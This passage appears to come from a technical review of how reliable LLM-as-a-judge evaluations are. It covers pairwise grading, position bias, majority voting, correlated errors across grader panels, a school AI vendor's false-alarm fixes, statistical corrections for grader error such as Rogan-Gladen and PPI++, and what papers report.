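Anand changed the template, the scale and the reference answers together, so the experiment cannot show which of them helped. The reference answers probably helped on maths questions, because they made GPT-4 accept far fewer wrong answers in the original MT-Bench study. The longer scale is less certain to have helped, because graders may use only a fraction of its points, as GPT-5 did in Landesberg's study. Adding criteria does not always help. In a pilot, a checklist version of Anand's generic rubric separated systems only about a quarter as well as the version that asked for one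 overall score.

A rubric that separates systems more widely may be doing so partly by something other than quality. With the generic rubric, answer length explained 13% to 17% of the variance between systems on the public benchmarks, and the reliability formula counts that length-related variance as signal. A team that changes its rubric therefore has to check the new one against human labels again, even if the ceiling has risen.

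### Choosing between answers

In Anand's pairwise experiment, four graders compared each of 12 systems with a fixed baseline, GPT-4o-mini, on 24 items. Each comparison ran twice in each order. The single-grader ceiling was 0.986 (95% interval 0.934 to 1.000), so one grader was enough to reach a reliability of 0.8.

This ceiling is high partly because the chosen systems had widely different win rates, from 10% to 87%. Without the 2023 models, the ceiling was 0.954 when the system came first and 0.974 when the baseline did. Anand's claim that even the lower ends of the intervals exceed every pointwise ceiling in the study holds for the panel of nine graders but not for the six current graders. Their pointwise ceilings were 0.83 to 0.93 on three of the four item sets, and the interval without the 2023 models starts below that, at 0.824. Pairwise grading probably reduces disagreement between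 graders, but by less than the gap between 0.986 and 0.600 suggests.

A ceiling near 1 also doesn't mean that one grader can detect small gains. The system × grader component was 0.0011, so with one grader the minimum detectable difference cannot fall below

1.96 × √(2 × 0.0011) = 0.092

or 9.2 percentage points of win rate, however many items the team adds. With 30 items it was 19.1 points, and with 500 it was 10.1. Anand collected 53 gains in win rate from published papers and found a median of 7.0 points. At the benchmarks' usual sizes, 70% of the gains were too small for one grader to detect, and 51% were too small for two. Like the pointwise comparison, this applies one experiment's precision to claims that other graders and items produced, so the percentages are rough.

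The pairwise format also adds an error that pointwise grading does not have. A system won 8.6 percentage points more often when the graders saw it first than when they saw it second. This advantage varied between systems, with a standard deviation of 7.3 points and a maximum of 25, although some of the variation is chance because each system had only about 20 usable items. Because of this variation, a team cannot rank the systems fairly by always showing the baseline second. That would raise each system's win rate above its average over both orders by half of that system's advantage, which leaves an error of about five points in a typical comparison of two systems. Grading in both orders removes the whole effect but requires twice as many gradings.

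### When choices and scores disagree

In Yagubyan's study, the two graders kept picking winners in pairwise comparisons although they gave the two sets of answers almost the same average scores. Yagubyan concludes that a forced choice can exaggerate a very small difference. Anand's results suggest instead that choosing is easier than scoring, and that scores lose information.

Both can be true, because whole-point scores can hide a small difference that a direct comparison picks up. Suppose one answer deserves 9.1 and the other 9.3. A grader that gives whole points scores both 9, but it could still correctly prefer the second answer every time. If both answers deserve 9.2, the scores tie again, but any preference reflects chance, position or style. Yagubyan's answers scored near the top of the scale, where the scores don't distinguish these two cases.

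Reference labels can show whether pairwise verdicts reflect real preferences when scores tie. Landesberg had GPT-5 grade 7,000 pairs by score and by pairwise comparison, then checked the results against reference labels. The scores tied on 59.8% of the pairs, while the pairwise prompt, which allowed ties, produced them on only 3.9%. The reference labels favoured one answer in 3,662 of the pairs with tied scores. The pairwise verdict picked that answer 78.5% of the time, and its accuracy rose from 66.3% when the reference gap was small to 94.1% when it was large. Many of the pairwise preferences between answers with tied scores therefore reflected a real difference.

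The same figures also support Yagubyan. The scores and the reference labels both tied on about 520 pairs. GPT-5 declared only about 270 pairwise ties, and about 77 of those were on pairs where the reference labels did not tie. That leaves at most about 193 ties among the 520 pairs, so GPT-5 must have named a winner on at least 60% of them.

Yagubyan's 29 pairs have no human labels, so nobody can tell which explanation fits them. If several people compared the same pairs and mostly agreed with the graders' stable choices, that would mean the scores were too coarse. An even split among people would mean the choices came from something other than quality. A team can run this check on a sample of its own close pairs. Even when the choices are right, a system that is only slightly better on every question wins 100% of the time, so it helps to report average scores next to the win rate.

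### A vote finds the grader's usual verdict

Majority voting reduces random variation within one grader. Yagubyan measured how quickly by drawing votes at random from the 50 repeats of each comparison and checking whether their majority matched the majority of all 50.

| Items | Votes for a 90% match | Votes for a 95% match |
|---|---|---|
| All 29 questions | 3 | 11 |
| Flip rate below 10% | 1 | 3 |
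| Flip rate of 10% or more | 15 | More than 50 |

One vote matched 86.6% of the time, which is almost exactly 100% minus the mean flip rate, as it must be. (The last entry in the table is possible only if the simulation could draw the same vote more than once. Otherwise, 50 votes would always match.)

This curve measures agreement with the grader's own majority verdict, which may be wrong. Yagubyan calls verdicts that differ from that majority "incorrect outcomes" and estimates that taking 11 votes reduces them from about 14 to 5 per 100 questions. These verdicts are unusual for the grader but not necessarily wrong, so the number of wrong verdicts may rise or fall as they become rarer.

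Suppose a grader chooses the better answer 60% of the time on one item and 40% of the time on another, and that its votes are independent. A majority of three votes will be right 65% of the time on the first item (0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4) and 35% of the time on the second.

| Votes | Right on the first item | Right on the second item | Average accuracy | Two rounds of voting agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
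| 1 | 60% | 40% | 50% | 52% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | 50% | 54% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% | 50% | 63% |
| 51 | 93% | 7% | 50% | 86% |

Voting raises accuracy on the first item and lowers it by the same amount on the second, so the grader becomes far more repeatable but its average accuracy stays at 50%. Voting improves overall accuracy only if, on items where the grader's verdicts vary, its more frequent verdict is right more often than wrong.

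In practice, there may be few unstable verdicts for repeated votes to improve. Yang and colleagues had single models vote several times on each LLMBar item at a temperature of 0.7, and measured how strongly the errors on an item were correlated. A correlation of 1 means that all the votes on an item are right or all are wrong. The correlations were 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for the MiniMax models. The smallest Qwen3 model was right on 46.3% of items with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five.

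Their statistical model explains why the gain is so small. Each item has its own probability q that a vote is right, and q varies between items with variance p(1 − p)ρ, where p is the grader's overall accuracy and ρ is the correlation. When ρ is near 1, almost every q is close to 0 or 1, and voting changes almost nothing. Three independent votes would raise a grader's accuracy from 85% to 94%, but with a correlation of 0.7, the model predicts only 85.5%. For juries of one repeated language model, its predictions had a median error of 0.8 percentage points on LLMBar, compared with 7.8 for predictions that assumed independence.

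Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, found many stable errors when GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 answered several versions of the same finance questions, for example with the options reordered or the question rephrased. Of the 2,014 wrong answers, 60% were highly consistent across versions, and in 78% of those, the model gave the same wrong answer every time. Keeping only the consistent answers would have lowered the error rate from 8.7% to 5.8%. Consistency is therefore some evidence of correctness, but most of the errors would pass such a filter. The models were answering questions rather than grading, so the exact percentages may not apply to grading.

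### Voting across wordings and orders

Repeating one prompt cannot reveal an error that the prompt causes. Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, give the example of two graders that each choose answer A half the time across different wordings of the prompt. One chooses at random on every call. The other always chooses A with half of the wordings and B with the rest. Repeats of a single prompt expose the first grader's randomness but make the second look perfectly reliable. The "response law" in the title is the pattern of verdict probabilities across wordings, which differs between these graders although their averages are the same.

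They measured both kinds of variation on 40 items, with 48 wordings, both orders and four calls for each combination. When they lowered the temperature of Qwen3.6 27B from 1 to 0, the chance that two calls with the same prompt disagreed fell from 35% to 0.6%, but the variation between wordings rose almost fivefold, from 0.011 to 0.054. Lowering the temperature can turn randomness within each wording into a fixed difference between wordings. For example, if one wording gives A a 60% chance at a temperature of 1 and another gives it 40%, then at 0 the first always gives A and the second always gives B.

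Voting over several wordings and both orders addresses this, but it makes the rule for ties important. Feng and colleagues took four votes per item, from two wordings in both orders. At a temperature of zero, Qwen's four votes split evenly between the two answers on 38.75% of items, up from 19.06% at a temperature of 1. Nearly all the even splits at zero in their experiments came from position bias, because all four calls chose whichever answer came first and so gave each answer two votes.

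The effect of the lower temperature on accuracy depended on how those ties were scored. Accuracy fell by 1.9 percentage points if a tie counted as no decision, and rose by 8.0 points if a coin toss settled it. Neither change is clearly different from zero, but the 9.8-point gap between them is. The gap equals half the increase in ties because a coin toss is right half the time.

Feng and colleagues also used test calls to decide between one call and a four-vote majority for each combination of grader, temperature and tie rule. On 120 new items, the method they chose was 5.9 points more accurate than the one they rejected, averaged over five planned settings. That gap overstates the benefit of running the test. Across all eight settings, a team that skipped the test and always made one call would have lost only 0.9 points of accuracy, while a team that always voted would have lost 3.4.

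### Why nine graders can be worth two

A panel of different models can reduce errors that are specific to one grader, including consistent ones that repeats never remove. How much it helps depends on whether the graders make their mistakes on different items. Suppose each grader's error has variance v and every pair of graders has an error correlation of φ. The average of k graders then has an error variance of v(1 + (k − 1)φ)/k. The average of n independent graders has v/n. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent graders that the panel is worth:

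n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this formula to nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and Kohli compared their verdicts with the majority of 100 human labels per item. The mean correlation was 0.39, so the nine graders were worth 2.18 independent ones. At the same correlation, adding nine more graders would raise this only to 2.35, and adding any number would not raise it above 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

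The panel of nine graders was right on 72.0% of the items, but would have reached about 94% if the graders' errors had been independent. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Changing the wording or the temperature made almost no difference to the correlation between their errors, and asking for step-by-step reasoning increased it. Two established methods of weighting the votes were tried, and on every data set they closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's actual accuracy and the accuracy expected with independent errors.

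Kohli emphasises that the best single grader matched the panel on that data set (71.8%) and beat it on three others, by as much as 6.5 points. But finding the best grader requires labelled items. The nine graders averaged 67.5%, so the panel was 4.5 points better than a grader picked at random. A panel is therefore a reasonable choice for a team without labelled items, while a team that has them may do better with a single tested grader.

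Stronger graders still make correlated errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs from RewardBench. Each was right on 91% to 93% of the pairs, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which makes the three equivalent to 1.41 independent graders. Two graders that are each wrong on 10% of items would both be wrong on 1% of items if their errors were independent, but on 6% if their errors had a correlation of 0.56.

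Adding weaker graders makes a panel's errors more independent but may not improve its verdicts. A panel of six frontier models and five small open ones was equivalent to 3.83 independent graders, but its majority vote was right on 91.5% of the RewardBench pairs, compared with 93.3% for a panel of only GPT, Claude and Grok. On a second data set, about safety, the larger panel did better, at 71.3% against 68.0%. The formula measures only how much averaging reduces variance, so the panel's accuracy has to be checked separately.

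Correlated votes also distort significance tests. Ten graders that judge 100 pairs produce 1,000 votes on only 100 independent items. In 28% of simulated comparisons on one part of RewardBench, Hossain and colleagues got a significant result when they treated every vote as independent, but not when they used the correct method, which treats each pair as one observation.

Graders from different model families still share some of their errors. In Anand's data, five open models disagreed 2.17 times as much across families as within them, after adjusting for how much of the scale each one used, but mixing families did not reduce the number of graders needed. Kohli found an average error correlation of 0.39 between families and 0.44 within them, and the most correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different families. Yang and colleagues also found that mixed-family juries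 did worse than they would have if their members' errors were independent. A team should therefore measure the correlation on its own labelled items instead of assuming that models from different providers make different mistakes. In Kohli's data, about 200 items gave a stable estimate.

The rubric may be one cause of shared errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) collected 84 errors that another automated grader had made with high confidence, and three language models given the same criteria each repeated 80 or 81 of them. The paper suggests that the text of a criterion can point clearly to one answer while the human label differs. Every grader that follows the text then makes the same mistake, and rewriting the criterion would help more than adding graders to the panel.

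These results are consistent with the advice to add graders when the system × grader component limits a comparison, because that component includes only the preferences on which graders differ. Anand tested the advice by averaging graders in groups of two and three, and the component shrank almost exactly as the formula predicts. If all the graders reward long answers, however, that shared preference looks like a real difference between systems, and a larger panel measures it more precisely. Adding graders makes a result depend less on which ones the team chose, but doesn't remove the mistakes they share.

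### MagicSchool's false alarms

*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes how MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for schools, combined several of these remedies. The company uses 21 graders, each of which looks for one kind of failure, such as unsafe replies to students, excessive praise or mathematical errors. Analysts review what the graders flag. Most flags were false alarms. A second model re-examined 140,000 flags and failed to confirm 94% of them.

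The company made three changes:

- For most graders, the same model now reads a reply three to five times and flags it only if every run fails it. The process stops at the first pass, so most replies still need only about one call.
- Each grader uses whichever of three models worked best for its task.
- Most rubrics now demand clearer failures. The old rubric for excessive praise could flag a reply for three praise phrases. The new one requires that the praise be unambiguous, dominate the reply and displace educational content.

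On 2,482 synthetic test cases, the number of flags fell from 4,002 to 88. Reviewers confirmed 24 of the old flags and 43 of the new ones, so precision (the share of flags that are real failures) rose from 0.6% to 48.9%.

A unanimous rule, which fails a reply only if every run fails it, can reduce false alarms. If a grader wrongly fails a good reply 20% of the time, three independent runs all fail it only 0.8% of the time. But the rule also misses more real failures. If the grader catches a real failure 90% of the time, all three runs catch it only 73% of the time. And a good reply that the grader fails every time remains a false alarm after any number of runs.

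But the repeats cannot explain most of MagicSchool's gain. The team first moved three graders from one run to three without changing their rubrics, and flags fell by about 40%. If flags had fallen that much across all 21 graders without losing any real failures, precision would have risen only from 0.6% to 1%. Five of the graders still use a single run, including one for reading level whose flags fell from 11.3% of cases to none. The number of confirmed failures also rose. A unanimous rule can only remove flags, so the additional failures must come from the new rubrics or models, or from differences in how reviewers checked the two sets. Based on their records, Rohlfs and colleagues identify the rubric changes as the main cause, but they did not test each change separately.

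The size of the improvement is uncertain too. Reviewers checked all 88 new flags by hand but used fixed rules for many of the old ones. The team also chose its settings and reported the result on the same 2,482 cases, so precision on new cases may be lower.

To check that the new graders had not simply become too lenient, the team put together 570 replies with severe and obvious failures. For most kinds of failure, it prompted a language model to write the replies, and people reviewed every case. The new graders caught all 570, whereas some of the old graders had missed up to 27% of the failures they were given. This is good evidence that the new graders catch blatant failures, but the team has no comparable measure for moderate ones, which the new rubrics are more likely to let through.

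## Correcting a score for the grader's mistakes

Better rubrics, votes and panels lower a grader's error rates but rarely bring them to zero. A team that knows the remaining error rates can correct the final score for them, much as you can subtract 80 grams from the reading of a scale that shows 80 grams too much. The correction applies only to the average score and doesn't identify which individual verdicts were wrong.

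### Which way the raw share is wrong

The raw share is the share of answers that the grader accepts. If θ is the share of answers that are truly good, then

raw share = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

The first part comes from good answers that the grader accepts, and the second from bad answers that it wrongly accepts. A grader with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 gives these results:

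| Truly good answers | Raw share | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 36% | +26 points |
| 50% | 60% | +10 points |
| 60% | 66% | +6 points |
| 75% | 75% | 0 |
| 90% | 84% | −6 points |

The grader's mistakes make a weak system's score too high, because there are many bad answers to wrongly accept, and a strong system's score too low, because there are many good answers to wrongly reject. The two kinds of mistake cancel only when θ equals (1 − specificity)/(2 − sensitivity − specificity), which is 75% here. If a grader makes only one kind of mistake, its scores are always off in the same direction.

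Grading more answers doesn't remove this bias. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, simulated the same grader on 1,000 answers. Ordinary 95% confidence intervals around the raw share almost never contained the true value, except when θ was near the point where the grader's mistakes cancel out.

### The Rogan-Gladen correction

Solving the equation for θ gives a correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978, for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test:

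corrected share = (raw share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With the same grader, one system's raw share of 60% becomes (0.60 + 0.7 − 1)/(0.9 + 0.7 − 1), or 50%, and another system's raw share of 66% becomes 60%. The raw gap of 6 points understated the real gap of 10.

The denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to quality. If the grader has the same error rates for both systems, the raw gap is J times the true gap. Here the raw gap is 0.6 × 10 = 6.

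For a scale with more than two categories, Lee and colleagues replace the two error rates with a table that shows, for each correct score, how often the grader gives each possible score. Every category needs enough human labels to estimate these rates, so they suggest merging rare categories.

### What the correction costs in precision

The error rates come from a calibration set, the items that both people and the grader have labelled, so they are uncertain too. With n test answers, m_bad calibration answers that people called bad and m_good that they called good, the variance of the corrected share is approximately

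[raw(1 − raw)/n + (1 − θ)² × spec(1 − spec)/m_bad + θ² × sens(1 − sens)/m_good] / J²

Suppose the team has 1,000 test answers and 100 calibration answers of each kind. For the system with a raw share of 60%, the terms are:

| Source of uncertainty | Calculation | Variance before dividing by J² |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of test answers | 0.6 × 0.4 / 1,000 | 0.000240 |
| Estimate of specificity | 0.5² × 0.7 × 0.3 / 100 | 0.000525 |
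| Estimate of sensitivity | 0.5² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 100 | 0.000225 |
| Total | | 0.000990 |

Dividing the total by 0.6² gives a variance of 0.00275, so the standard error is 5.2 points and the 95% margin is 10.3 points. The raw share has a margin of only 3.0 points, but its interval of 57% to 63% does not include the true 50%. About three quarters of the corrected score's variance comes from the calibration set, so grading more test answers would help little.

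Lee and colleagues add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each of the two calibration counts, and about two of each to the test count. This makes the interval more accurate in small samples. In this example, the interval runs from 39% to 60%.

The gap between the two systems is more certain than either score, because an error in the shared calibration set moves both scores in the same direction. The scores' separate intervals are roughly 40% to 60% and 50% to 70%, but the margin of error for the 10-point gap is about 7.3 points, even if the systems answered different questions. The correction divides both the raw gap and most of its error by J, so it rarely changes whether a gap is significant. A team that only wants to know which system is better, and has good reason to think the error rates are the same for both, can skip the correction.

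### Dividing the labels between good and bad answers

For a weak system, specificity matters more than sensitivity because most of the answers are bad. Lee and colleagues derive an approximate rule for dividing a fixed number of labels:

m_bad / m_good = (1/raw share − 1) × √((1 − specificity)/(1 − sensitivity))

If the raw share is 36%, the rule divides 200 labels into 151 bad answers and 49 good ones, which reduces the margin from 14.4 points with an equal split to 12.1. If the raw share is 60%, the rule gives 107 bad answers and 93 good ones, so an equal split is just as good. The error rates in the formula come from a small pilot, for example ten answers of each kind. The team doesn't know whether an answer is good or bad until people have labelled it, so this plan is most useful when a collection of labelled answers already exists.

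### When human labels alone are better

The team in the example has paid for 200 human labels. If it had used them on a random sample of the system's answers and ignored the grader, the margin would have been 6.9 points instead of the 10.3 from the Rogan-Gladen correction. Even with unlimited test answers, the Rogan-Gladen margin would only fall to 8.9.

Lee and colleagues work out when the correction is more precise than using the same number of human labels directly. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 0.854, even with unlimited test answers. When both are 0.9, the correction is more precise only if the true share is between 17% and 83%. None of the seven graders they tested on Chatbot Arena comparisons was accurate enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came closer than weaker graders. On AlpacaEval, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough, so the result depends on the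 task as well as the grader.

### Prediction-powered inference

The main alternative, prediction-powered inference, dates from 2023. It measures the grader's average error on the calibration set and subtracts it from the raw share:

corrected share = raw share on test items − (grader's share − human share on calibration items)

If the grader accepts 60% of the calibration answers and people accept 50%, the average error is 10 percentage points. Subtracting that error corrects a raw share of 60% on the test answers to 50%. The method doesn't require estimates of sensitivity or specificity. It also works for scores on a scale, because the average error can be measured in points on that scale.

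A refined version, PPI++, gives the grader only as much weight as it deserves:

corrected share = human share on calibration items + λ × (grader's share on test items − grader's share on calibration items)

With λ = 0, the estimate uses only the human labels, and with λ = 1 it is ordinary prediction-powered inference. The best λ depends on how closely the grader's verdicts follow the human ones. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give variance formulas for all these methods. Applied to the example, with 200 calibration answers drawn at random, they give these 95% margins:

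| Method | 1,000 test answers | Unlimited test answers |
|---|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen | 10.3 points | 8.9 points |
| Human labels alone | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| PPI++ | 5.7 | 5.5 |

Chen, Lu and colleagues prove that, in large samples, Rogan-Gladen always has a larger variance than prediction-powered inference when the calibration items are a random sample of the test population and the grader is imperfect. This is because Rogan-Gladen does not use the share of good answers in the calibration set, which is a decent estimate of the system's score. They also prove that, for pass or fail verdicts, no method can do better than PPI++ in large samples under the same conditions. Maximum likelihood, which finds the true share and error rates that best fit all the data, does equally well. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) develops a constrained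 form of maximum likelihood in which the error rates can vary between kinds of output.

The differences between correction methods can be large in practice. Chen, Lu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 to estimate how often Chatbot Arena users preferred Claude Opus 4 to each of three rivals, with human labels for 10% of the comparisons. The graders' sensitivity and specificity added up to only 1.14 to 1.46. Rogan-Gladen gave 90% intervals 0.76 to 0.96 wide, which rule out almost nothing, while PPI++ gave intervals 0.27 to 0.30 wide. But the 41 to 49 human labels alone would have given intervals about 0.25 wide by the usual formula, so the graders seem to have added no precision.

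### When calibration and test items differ

Rogan-Gladen has the important advantage of remaining valid when the shares of good answers in the calibration and test sets differ, as long as the grader's error rate on good answers is the same in both sets and so is its error rate on bad answers. Prediction-powered inference requires the average error to be the same in both sets, and the average error changes with the mix of good and bad answers.

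Suppose the team calibrates the same grader on an old collection in which only 25% of the answers are good. The grader accepts 45% of them, so it overstates the share of good answers by 20 points. Prediction-powered inference subtracts those 20 points from the new system's raw 60% and gives 40%. PPI++ gives about 31% because it relies even more on the old labels. Rogan-Gladen still gives the correct 50%. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations where the true share of good answers was 50% in the test set and between 25% and 75% in the calibration set.

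The condition for Rogan-Gladen can also fail, for example if the old system's errors were more obvious than the new one's. Lee and colleagues suggest estimating the error rates separately for groups such as short and long answers, correcting within each group and combining the results. If the team draws the calibration set at random from the answers under test, PPI++ is the better choice.

### How many human labels a grader can save

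In the example, PPI++ with unlimited test answers is as precise as 320 human labels, although the team paid for only 200. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that this factor of 1.6 is the most that any unbiased method could achieve with this grader and a random calibration set. The general limit for pass or fail verdicts is

largest saving factor = 1 / (1 − r²)

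where r is the correlation between the grader's verdicts and the human labels. In the example, r² is 0.375.

Their main result applies to systems that are at least as good at the task as the grader is at grading it. If the grader agrees with the human labels at least 50% of the time, but no more often than the system gives good answers, r² can't exceed one half. The grader can then save at most half of the human labels, however many answers it grades. This is usually the case when a team uses an existing model to grade a new and better one on a task where grading is about as hard as answering.

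The limit applies even when agreement is high. When nearly all the answers are good, as in the earlier medical example, a grader can agree with people on 95% of them by calling every answer good without reading it. Such verdicts carry no information about the human ones, so they don't reduce the number of human labels needed.

The saving can be larger when grading is easier than answering, for example because the grader has a reference answer. If the grader makes half as many mistakes as the system, the upper limit rises from two to four. In experiments with 2024 models, Dorner and colleagues found potential savings above a factor of two only when the strongest models graded a much weaker one, Llama 2 7B. Using the grader's probability for each verdict instead of a pass or fail increased the savings somewhat. Those models are out of date, but the proof of the upper limit doesn't depend on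 them.

### One calibration set for two systems

It is tempting to estimate the error rates once and use them for every system, because new labels are expensive. This is safe only if the grader makes mistakes at the same rates for each system. In the comparison of X and Y, people found 60 good answers from each, but the grader's specificity was 90% for X and 70% for Y. Here is what the correction does to the raw scores of 62% and 70%:

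| Error rates used | X | Y | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each system's own | 60% | 60% | 0 points |
| X's for both | 60% | 69% | 9 |
| Y's for both | 48% | 60% | 12 |
| Average of the two | 55% | 65% | 10 |

Separate calibration removes the false gap, and each version of shared calibration makes it larger. With shared error rates, the corrected gap is the raw gap divided by J, so the correction magnifies any error in the raw gap.

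*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found this problem with real models. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test. Two graders read each model's reasoning, with the final answer removed, and judged whether it led to the correct option. The true labels came from the answer key. For shared calibration, Fiedler used only the labels for Qwen's answers. The table gives Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points.

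| Subject and grader | True gap | Raw gap | Rogan-Gladen, shared | Rogan-Gladen, separate | PPI++, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, Mistral Large | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | −0.2 | +14.9 |
| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 | −6.6 | +13.7 |
| Maths, Mistral Large | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −3.7 | −0.9 |
| Maths, Gemma 4 31B | +0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 | −0.8 | −0.8 |

In biology, Gemma was slightly more accurate than Qwen, but the raw scores ranked it lower. Mistral Large, the grader, accepted 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates put Gemma far behind, and the 95% intervals for the difference excluded zero. When the grader's error rates on Qwen's answers were used to correct Gemma's raw score of 70%, the result was 24%, although Gemma's true accuracy was 77%.

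Separate calibration removed the false certainty, but the Rogan-Gladen intervals for biology were about 100 points wide. The PPI++ estimates had the right direction but overstated the gap. With Mistral Large, the PPI++ interval ran from 5.9 to 23.7 points and narrowly excluded the true value. Both graders' estimates rely on the same human labels, so an unlucky calibration sample could explain both overestimates.

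Shared calibration can be misleading when two models are nearly tied. In maths, the models were practically equal, yet shared calibration produced a significant difference with both graders. Fiedler proposes comparing J between systems before sharing a calibration set. This test clearly detected a difference in biology, but in maths the intervals for the difference in J included zero, so the test would not have prevented the error.

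Comparing only J across systems can also miss a large error. Suppose the grader has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 for one system, and the reverse for another, so J is 0.6 for both. If half of each system's answers are good, the grader will mark 60% of the first system's answers as good and 40% of the second's. This 20-point gap is false, and using the same calibration for both systems widens it to 33 points. A team should therefore compare sensitivity and specificity separately.

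Prediction-powered inference has the same problem. Fiedler shows that when it uses one system's labels to correct another system's score, its only unbiased version is identical to Rogan-Gladen. Testing whether the error rates are equal also requires labels from every system, so shared calibration saves much less labelling than it was meant to.

### When to leave a score uncorrected

If sensitivity and specificity add up to nearly 1, J is close to zero and Rogan-Gladen magnifies every error. With both rates at 0.6 and the same numbers of test and calibration answers as before, a score of 50% has a margin of 37 points. The team needs a better grader, or it can use the human labels directly. PPI++ is less risky here because it gives a poor grader little weight, but that also means the grader adds almost nothing to the estimate.

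Correction can make the gap between two models' scores less accurate. On MMLU-Pro's law questions, Mistral Large gave raw scores of 72% and 70% to models whose true accuracies were 33% and 31%. Those scores were too inflated to report, but the errors happened to cancel, so the raw gap of 2.5 points was almost exactly right. Shared calibration changed the gap to 12.6 points, with an interval from −7 to +37, which was not fit to report either.

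Having too few labels causes a similar problem. In the earlier medical example, people found only ten dangerous answers among 200, so the grader's specificity could be between 12% and 74%. If the grader accepts 96% of a large new set, the corrected share could be anything from 81% to 97%, even if the sensitivity is exactly right. A corrected share below 0% or above 100% is another warning sign. Software usually replaces such values with 0% or 100%, so the original figure is worth checking.

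Lee and colleagues measured how too few labels affect rankings. They ranked six systems from Chatbot Arena across 100 random splits of the data and counted how often the whole order matched the human ranking.

| Grader | Share of data used for calibration | Correct order, raw | Correct order, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10% | 0% | 37% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 7% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10% | 86% | 46% |
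| GPT-4.1 | 40% | 61% | 75% |

GPT-4.1's raw scores already ranked the systems well. When the error rates were estimated from few labels, the correction added noise that outweighed the bias it removed, but it helped when there were more labels. Using the same error rates for every system could not have changed the order, so these changes in ranking come from estimating the rates separately for each system.

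If the grader's error rates differ between systems and the team can't collect separate labels for each system, it should not apply the same correction to all of them. It can instead compare the systems on a smaller set of answers labelled by people, or report only how often the named grader accepted each system's answers.

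## Reporting the result so that others can judge it

Readers need to know how a team produced its scores, whether or not it corrected them. A report that gives only "X 62%, Y 70%" leaves out the number of questions and the grader's error rates, so readers can't tell whether the gap reflects a real difference between X and Y.

### What papers disclose now

Anand audited arXiv papers from 2024 to 2026 to see how much of this information they give. Five search queries, fixed in advance, found 628 papers. Anand drew 320 of them at random, and a language model coded 312. For each question, the model had to quote a passage that answered it or reply that the paper did not give the answer. Of the 312 papers, 227 used a model grader to compare systems.

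| Information | Share of papers that give it |
|---|---|
| Name of the grading model | 91.2% |
| Number of items | 70.0% |
| Any measure of uncertainty | 45.8% |
| Exact version of the grader | 38.8% |
| Whether the evaluation was repeated | 19.8% |
| Control of answer order | 15.9% |

The caption of Anand's table gives the number of papers as 92, but the text gives 227. The percentages fit only the larger number. For example, 19.8% is 45 out of 227, but the closest possible values with 92 papers are 19.6% (18 papers) and 20.7% (19 papers). The 92 probably comes from an earlier draw of 120 papers, for which Anand gives rates of 20.7% and 45.7%, or 19 and 42 out of 92. The abstract's "audit of 628 papers" counts the whole pool, but only about half of those papers were coded.

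To check the coding, a person coded 30 papers without seeing the model's answers. The person and the model disagreed about whether the evaluation was repeated in one paper, giving a kappa of 0.89. A second model agreed with the first much less (kappa 0.47), and the two models' estimates were 29% and 15%. Anand trusts the first model because its answers closely matched the person's, but the test is small because only five or six of the 30 papers mentioned repeats.

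Several of the other percentages are less exact. The person found the number of items in all 30 papers and the model missed it in four, so 70.0% is probably too low. For uncertainty, Anand gives a range of 46% to 67%. The figure for answer order includes papers with pointwise grading, where order doesn't matter, so the share among pairwise papers is probably higher. The 19.8% for repeats is more likely too high, because it includes papers that called the grader twice only to swap the answers. Even allowing for these errors, most papers don't report whether a second run would have given the same result.

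Anand also asked whether better-documented gains were more likely to exceed the minimum detectable difference on MT-Bench. Of 35 gains from papers that named both the grader and the number of items, 14 (40%) did, compared with 6 of 25 (24%) from other papers. A difference of this size could easily be due to chance.

### What an interval covers

Papers that do report uncertainty may still leave readers guessing, because an interval only covers the conditions that the team allowed to vary. The eight-point gap between X and Y can have at least three intervals:

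| What could have been different | 95% interval for Y's lead |
|---|---|
| The grading run, with a flip rate of 5% | 2 to 14 points |
| The questions | −1.5 to 17.5 points |
| The questions and the grader | −5 to 21 points |

The last row assumes that a grader's preferences shift each system's pass rate by an amount with a standard deviation of 3 points. Each of the three intervals is correct for a different claim. But a team that reports only the first, without explaining it, will appear to have shown that Y is better.

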